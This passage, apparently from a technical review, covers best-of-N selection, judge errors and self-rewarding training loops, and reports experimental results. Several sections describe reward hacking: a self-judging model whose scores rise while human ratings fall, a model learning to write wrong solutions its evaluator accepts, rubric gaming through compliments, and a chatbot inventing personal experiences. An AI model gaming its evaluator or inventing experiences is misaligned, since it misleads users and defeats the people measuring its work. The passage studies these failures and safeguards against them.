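With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most about

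$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's typical error on ordinary drafts (the root mean square). The first term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to contain a good reply. The second grows because best-of-N can make a rare draft up to $N$ times as likely to appear, and the judge may be badly wrong about exactly those drafts. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the second term is 0.2 at $N = 16$ and 1.0 at $N = 400$, where the guarantee is empty. This is a worst case, though Huang and colleagues prove that there are situations in which the loss really does grow this way.

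The proposed remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much selection can favour any one draft, using the same formula as constrained pessimistic sampling. Once the developer has fixed that limit, quality has a guaranteed minimum however many drafts the model writes.

They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the writer and 8,192 drafts. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single draft:

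| Judge | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the poor results seen with the weakest judge but made little difference with the two best. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned its limit for each task but kept best-of-N at 8,192 drafts. A smaller $N$ might have avoided much of the loss with OASST.

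### Penalising unusual drafts

InferenceTimePessimism limits the influence of every high score, whether or not there is a reason to distrust it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of drafts that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the judge's internal activations on typical responses from the writer. It predicts these well for responses like those it has seen and badly for strange ones, so its error measures how unusual a draft is. The adjusted score is

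$$\text{judge's score}-\lambda\times\text{prediction error}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues call this caution.

In one example, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but the solution calculates half of David's amount instead. The judge ranked this long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct solution rose from 976th to first with the penalty.

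The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the writer and OASST as the judge. The small network saw only GSM8K problems in training, so the other two test sets were unfamiliar. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
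| Judge with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also beat the judge's best result, which pessimistic selection rarely did. On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar response and ignoring the judge's score worked best. That result partly reflects how bad the judge was, and a developer in that position should replace the judge.

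Penalising unusual replies may suit mathematics better than conversation. Correct solutions in the requested format look much alike, but the best reply to a personal question may be unusual. Too strong a penalty could bring back the bland replies that ranking by probability tends to favour.

### When the writer is also the judge

The language-model experiments described so far all used separate reward models. Huang and colleagues' theory allows the score to come from the same model that generates the replies, but they didn't test that. The closest evidence comes from ranking by probability, where a model scores its own drafts. Meena's replies became less sensible at $N = 400$, and most of the probability-based measures that Kang and colleagues tested on mathematics stopped improving after 16 samples.

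The most relevant experiment on prompted self-judging involves revision. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both author and judge for 23 college application essays. The judge scored each essay and gave feedback, the author rewrote it, and this repeated five times. Three human annotators also rated each version on the same criteria.

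With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. But people agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores were still rising at the end.

When another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so poor judging alone doesn't explain the gap between the model's scores and the human ones. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. This is mildly encouraging for generate-and-rank, because independent drafts have no shared history of revisions and the system can judge each one in a new conversation.

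Training a model on its own evaluations optimizes against the evaluator much more strongly than choosing among sampled replies does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained this way eventually learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted, so accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Supplying the correct answers for 1% of prompts prevented this.

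Nobody appears to have measured how human ratings change as a modern chatbot chooses among 4, 16, 64 or more of its own replies. A misconception that affects both how the model writes replies and how it ranks them may not do much more harm as the number of candidates grows, because it already appears in most of the drafts. The greater danger is a rare kind of bad reply that the model ranks too highly, since a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one.

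### Choosing N and selecting more carefully

The most reliable way to choose $N$ is to measure it. A developer can draw a pool of $K$ drafts for each of a few hundred messages, have people rate them all and sort each pool by the judge's score. If $r_j$ is the human rating of the draft with the $j$-th lowest score, the expected rating of the winner among $N$ drafts from that pool is

$$\sum_{j=N}^{K}\frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\,r_j$$

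The fraction is the chance that draft $j$ has the top score in a random group of $N$ drafts. Suppose four drafts, ordered from lowest to highest score, have human ratings of 3, 5, 8 and 4. The expected rating is 5.0 for $N = 1$, 5.5 for $N = 2$, 5.0 for $N = 3$ and 4.0 for $N = 4$, so two drafts would be best. One message is too few to draw a conclusion from, but averaging these expected ratings over many messages shows how quality changes with $N$, without generating any new drafts.

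The developer should choose $N$ on one half of the messages and check it on the other. When Gui and colleagues did this, limiting $N$ raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average compared with always using 32 drafts, and by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations. A pool of 32 drafts can't show what happens with more, so a curve that is still rising at 32 doesn't justify using 400. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could supply the ratings, which is cheaper. The self-judge's own ratings would be useless here because they would confirm its mistakes.

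Another option is to sample among the top drafts instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In soft best-of-N, the chance of showing a draft is proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the choice favors high scores. With $\lambda = 1$, drafts that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 have chances of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a judge they had made inaccurate only for the top 5% of replies. With about 50 or more drafts, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-N. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a version based on ranks did about as well as limiting $N$.

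The right amount of trust in the scores may differ between messages. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes adjusting it for each batch, with more caution when the scores have a heavy upper tail. This has the advantage of needing no human ratings at reply time. However, Gui and colleagues found that a cruder measure, the spread of the top scores, didn't predict which judges would fail, because high scores can come from excellent drafts as well as from scoring errors.

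The system can also generate drafts one at a time and show the first that meets a quality threshold. If 20% of drafts meet it, no draft is more than five times as likely to be shown as it would be in a single draw, however many drafts the system generates. Stopping early also saves computation. But if only one draft in 100 meets the threshold for a difficult message, the limit rises to 100 times, so the system also needs a maximum number of attempts.

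## Training a model on its own rankings

Developers can draw and rank drafts during training, instead of for every message, and change the weights so that the model's first draft resembles the reply that would have ranked highest.

Suppose a service sends a million replies a day. With $N = 16$, generate-and-rank requires 16 million drafts a day. Drawing 16 drafts for each of 100,000 training messages takes 1.6 million drafts, about as many as generate-and-rank would produce in two and a half hours. Scoring the drafts and updating the weights takes additional computation, but only once, and users no longer have to wait while the system ranks drafts.

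### Distilling best-of-N

Distillation means training a model to imitate the output of a procedure that takes more compute. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained models to match the distribution of replies that best-of-N produces. Their loss combines the KL divergence in both directions. One direction penalises the model for rarely writing replies that best-of-N often produces, and the other for often writing replies that best-of-N rarely produces.

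One round of distillation makes the model at most as good as best-of-N was with the original model, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out, so developers can repeat the process. The effect compounds quickly. A single draft falls below percentile $u$ of the judge's scores with probability $u$, so the winner of $N$ drafts does so with probability $u^N$. If the trained model copies those winners perfectly, the winner of $N$ of its drafts falls below $u$ with probability

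$$(u^N)^N = u^{N^2}$$

Two rounds with $N = 4$ therefore amount to best-of-16, three to best-of-64 and four to best-of-256.

Over-optimisation can therefore set in after a few rounds even if $N$ is small. In the earlier example, the judge ranks drafts perfectly except that the 1% it ranks highest are worthless. With $N = 4$, the average quality is 0.76 after one round, 0.79 after two, 0.51 after three and 0.08 after four.

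A developer who plans to sample several drafts per reply may prefer to train the model for that. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, optimised the quality of the reply that best-of-N selects instead of the quality of a single draft. Their models learned to mix their best responses with more varied ones. Suppose a message has two possible meanings, one 60% likely and the other 40%. A model that gets one draft should always answer the more likely meaning, and will be right 60% of the time. If it gets four drafts, and each is equally likely to answer either meaning, at least one will be right 94% of the time, though the judge still has to recognise it.

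### The training loop

When the model also does the ranking, one round goes like this:

1. Sample several candidates for each training message.
2. Have the model score or compare them.
3. Keep the winner, or pair it with a losing candidate.
4. Update the weights, then repeat with the updated model.

If the developer keeps only the winners, training simply makes them more probable. Google did this once with LaMDA, using turns that LaMDA had rated highly. With pairs, the usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a message $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the loss is

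$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a reply under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed reference copy, usually the model at the start of the round. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely the reply has become. The function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference copy.

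At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the winner's log-likelihood from −120 to −115 and lowers the loser's from −110 to −115. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in brackets is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would be the same if the winner's log-likelihood had fallen by 5 and the loser's by 15. DPO therefore favors raising the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's, which doesn't guarantee that the winner becomes more likely than it was before training.

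### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) described the best-known version of this loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good replies and 1,630 examples of how to judge replies. The model then wrote four candidates for each new prompt and scored each one out of 5, three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best candidate with the worst, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They did this twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942. In their experiments, adding only winning replies to the training data didn't help.

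After the first round of DPO, the model beat its predecessor in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The second round brought a similar gain. The researchers also compared replies to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which reply, and saw the same trend.

The model also seemed to become a better judge. It agreed with people about which of two replies was better 78.7% of the time before DPO and 81.7% after two rounds, although it got no further examples of judging. But people had written the replies in this test, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at judging its own replies, which changed with each round.

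Some of those changes are signs of drift. The average reply more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and GPT-4 may have favoured the replies partly because they were longer. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they didn't test safety.

### Ranking against written rules

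*Kimi K2*, a 2025 technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes self-ranking in a much larger training programme. For tasks such as creative writing, the model wrote several responses and ranked them by comparing them in pairs against rubrics, or lists of criteria. The general criteria included clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Other rules were meant to stop the model from gaming the rankings, for example by opening with a compliment or explaining why its own reply was good. Staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

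Moonshot used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. If $r$ is a response's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, and $\tau$ controls the size of the update, the loss is the average of

$$\left(r-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update. This is zero when the logarithm equals $(r-\bar r)/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, a response with a reward 0.2 above average should become about 1.5 times as likely.

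Moonshot trained the judge on preference data beforehand, and kept updating it during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that a program could check. Moonshot hoped that learning to recognise correct solutions would also make the judge better at assessing essays and advice. Kimi K2 did well with users, ranking fifth overall on a public leaderboard in July 2025, but that result reflects the whole training programme and is little evidence of how much self-ranking contributed.

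The rules penalised phrases such as "I might be wrong" and rewarded decisive answers, so the model may sound too certain about difficult questions, a side effect the report acknowledges. If the rules were used only to rank drafts at reply time, the model would still write some cautious drafts, and a developer could have them chosen by changing the ranking prompt. After training on the rankings, the model may rarely write cautious drafts.

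*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own rubrics could write a few trivial criteria that any answer would satisfy. The paper's training method therefore also rewards answers for meeting a reference rubric that the model didn't write.

### How far can a model get on its own verdicts?

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared training on a model's own verdicts with training on true labels. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is which from what they say, and each puzzle has exactly one solution.

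For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each of them 16 times. In the main setting, the researchers labeled a solution correct or wrong if at least 60% of its judgments (10 of 16) agreed on that label, and discarded the rest. They then paired solutions labeled correct with ones labeled wrong and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on puzzles with two to eight people. "Easy" puzzles have two or three people and "harder" ones have four or five:

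| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Easy puzzles, own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Easy puzzles, own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Easy then harder puzzles, own verdicts | 44.8% |
| Easy puzzles, true labels, one round | 46.6% |
| Easy puzzles with true labels, then harder ones with own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Easy puzzles with own verdicts, then harder ones with true labels | 53.3% |
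| Easy then harder puzzles, true labels | 53.3% |

The first round brought most of the gain. The 44.1% after three rounds is the best of four results, each from a different voting threshold in the last round. The other three thresholds gave 40.4% to 42.6%, so the later rounds may have added very little.

The model improved even though it was a poor judge. In a test with 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. DPO learns from pairs of solutions. If the model judges one right and one wrong solution independently at these rates, and accepts only one of them, it accepts the right one 60% of the time. Most of the training pairs that contain a right and a wrong solution therefore have the right one as the preferred solution.

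After one round of training, the model accepted 31 of the right solutions and only 9 of the wrong ones, raising that figure to 88%. Learning to solve the puzzles apparently also made it better at judging solutions, so using the same weights for both tasks can help as well as harm.

The training mostly made the model more consistent. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts solved a puzzle rose only from 78.0% before training to 78.8% after three rounds. A perfect judge choosing among 32 drafts would therefore have done about as well with the untrained model as with the trained one.

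Results also depended on the model's size. A model with 1 billion parameters improved from 7.8% to 8.4% at best. A model with 12 billion parameters reached 52.8% when it criticised and revised its solutions before forming pairs, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. However, that comparison used only one round of true labels, on easy puzzles, and the smaller model gained another 6.7 points from a second round on harder ones.

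Gains were also smaller on more ordinary problems. Training Gemma 3 4B on its own verdicts about 20,000 samples from a large reasoning dataset raised its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble telling a plausible but flawed solution from a correct one when the problem has no short answer to check.

### Playing replies forward before ranking them

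In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) ranked candidates by simulating the conversation that would follow each one, as Hwang and colleagues had done. They trained Llama-2-7B as a counsellor for motivational interviewing, a technique that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. They used GPT-3.5 to simulate patients who smoked or were obese, with 96 profiles that differed in details such as age and willingness to cooperate.

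At each turn, the counsellor writes several candidate replies. The system continues the conversation from each one for five more messages, three of them from the patient. GPT-3.5, with a different prompt, then scores each version of the conversation using two questionnaires, one about satisfaction with the session and one about the relationship with the therapist. The best and worst candidates form a training pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1, and the conversation continues from the best.

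With the simulated future, the average score rose from 3.45 to 3.98 over seven rounds of DPO. Without it, the score peaked at 3.78 in the fourth round and fell to 3.57 by the seventh. The difference between the two best versions was not statistically significant overall, though it was for the relationship questionnaire. The simulated future gave a higher score in all seven rounds, but each round builds on the last, so the seven results amount to one comparison between two training runs.

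GPT-3.5's weights stayed fixed, so the judge didn't change as the counsellor was trained. But the same simulator and questionnaires produced both the training pairs and the final scores, and no real patients talked to the trained counsellors. Some of the questions are also odd for a chatbot, such as whether the therapist shared its feelings and let the patient know when it was happy or sad. A chatbot can score higher on these by inventing personal experiences, as LaMDA did.

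### Does training on simulated users help real people?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) show why testing with real people matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a larger Qwen model prompted to play a user, and another was that same larger model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Two other models scored the conversations, so the assistant didn't judge itself.

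The researchers then had 283 people work on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply on each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

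The assistant trained with the help of the role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, compared with 68.5 for the untrained assistant, but this 20-point gain brought no measurable benefit to people. The improvement in *Preference Tree Optimization* could be just as misleading, because it was also measured with the simulator used for training.

Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personas improved results on a benchmark based on real requests, but fine-tuning it on real messages worked better. Using a larger role-playing model did not produce a statistically significant gain. Increasing the size of the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0%. The choice of simulator made no clear difference on mathematics or coding,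 where success depends less on how the user behaves.

### When the judge changes with the writer

When a model is trained on the replies its judge picks, the judge's mistakes affect later drafts as well as the current reply. Suppose drafts average 300 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the judge always picks the longest of four. Without training, the chosen replies average about 351 words, however long the chatbot runs. If the developer trains the model on the chosen replies and the standard deviation stays the same, the average draft grows to about 454 words after three rounds.

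Training can also remove alternatives. Suppose half of a model's drafts use idea A and half use idea B, and the judge always prefers A. With four drafts per reply, B wins only when all four use it, which happens 6% of the time. If the model learns to copy the winners, only 6% of its drafts will use B in the next round, and only about one in 65,000 will after a second round. A better judge added later would have almost nothing but A to choose from. The knights and knaves experiments showed no such loss, since 32 attempts still solved as many puzzles, but they measured only whether solutions were correct, which would not reveal a loss of variety in style or ideas.

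If the writer and the judge share weights, training can also make the judge less accurate. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, using Yuan and colleagues' method on safety questions. GPT-5 graded both the replies and the model's verdicts on them. Llama-3.1-8B initially agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of its replies, and three rounds of training raised its quality score from 89.9% to 92.2%. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, agreement fell from 71.8% to 44.4%, and the quality score fell from 88.6% to 45.4%.

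To test whether the quality of the verdicts caused the difference, the researchers reversed some of the larger model's correct verdicts. When this lowered its initial agreement to 72.1%, the quality score fell by 13.3 points over three rounds instead of rising.

They then repeated the training with a frozen judge, a copy of the model whose weights stay fixed. The first update was the same either way. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the writer, but by only 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. So most of the damage came from feedback between writer and judge, at least in this experiment. When the judge's initial verdicts were far worse, quality fell by a further 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one.

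Together with Qi and colleagues' results, this suggests that sharing weights amplifies whatever the model learns in the first rounds. A model that judges accurately enough becomes a better judge and produces better training pairs, while one that judges too poorly can get worse at both. The accuracy needed to improve varies by model and task, so the 72% and 85% figures aren't general thresholds.

### Safeguards

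Freezing the judge is the simplest way to break the feedback, but the judge keeps its original mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B mainly on prompts where its verdicts were unreliable, quality fell from 86.6% to 79.1% in the first round even with a frozen judge, and then stayed about the same. A frozen judge also can't improve as the writer does, which is one reason Yuan and colleagues updated theirs.

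A compromise is to update the judge slowly. Another method, CREAM, gives less weight to rankings that change from one round to the next. Like averaging repeated scores, this should filter out random errors but not errors the model makes consistently. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) mentions having the model also evaluate its own judgements, which adds no outside information either.

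Zhu and colleagues' own remedy is meant to preserve the model's ability to judge replies while it learns to write better ones. Before each round, they work out which changes to the weights would alter the model's judgments on 16 fixed examples. They then halve the part of each training update that points in those directions. If an update would move the weights 3 units in a direction that affects the judgments and 4 in one that doesn't, the weights would instead move 1.5 and 4.

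With this protection, Llama-3.2-3B's quality score ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, but the model was still worse than before training. For the three stronger models tested, the protection lowered the final score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Outside evidence can correct mistakes that these methods can only limit. Moonshot got this evidence from tasks whose results can be checked, and *V1* used such tasks to train one model to write and compare solutions. For ordinary conversation, the closest equivalent is new human ratings of the current model's replies. Ratings of older replies can miss faults that appear only as the model changes, such as increasingly long replies.

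True labels may be most useful after some self-training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on true labels first and the model's own verdicts second gave at most 48.0%, while the reverse order gave 53.3%. The second stage used harder puzzles, which could explain part of the difference. But when both stages used only easy puzzles, starting with the model's own verdicts still gave 53.2%.
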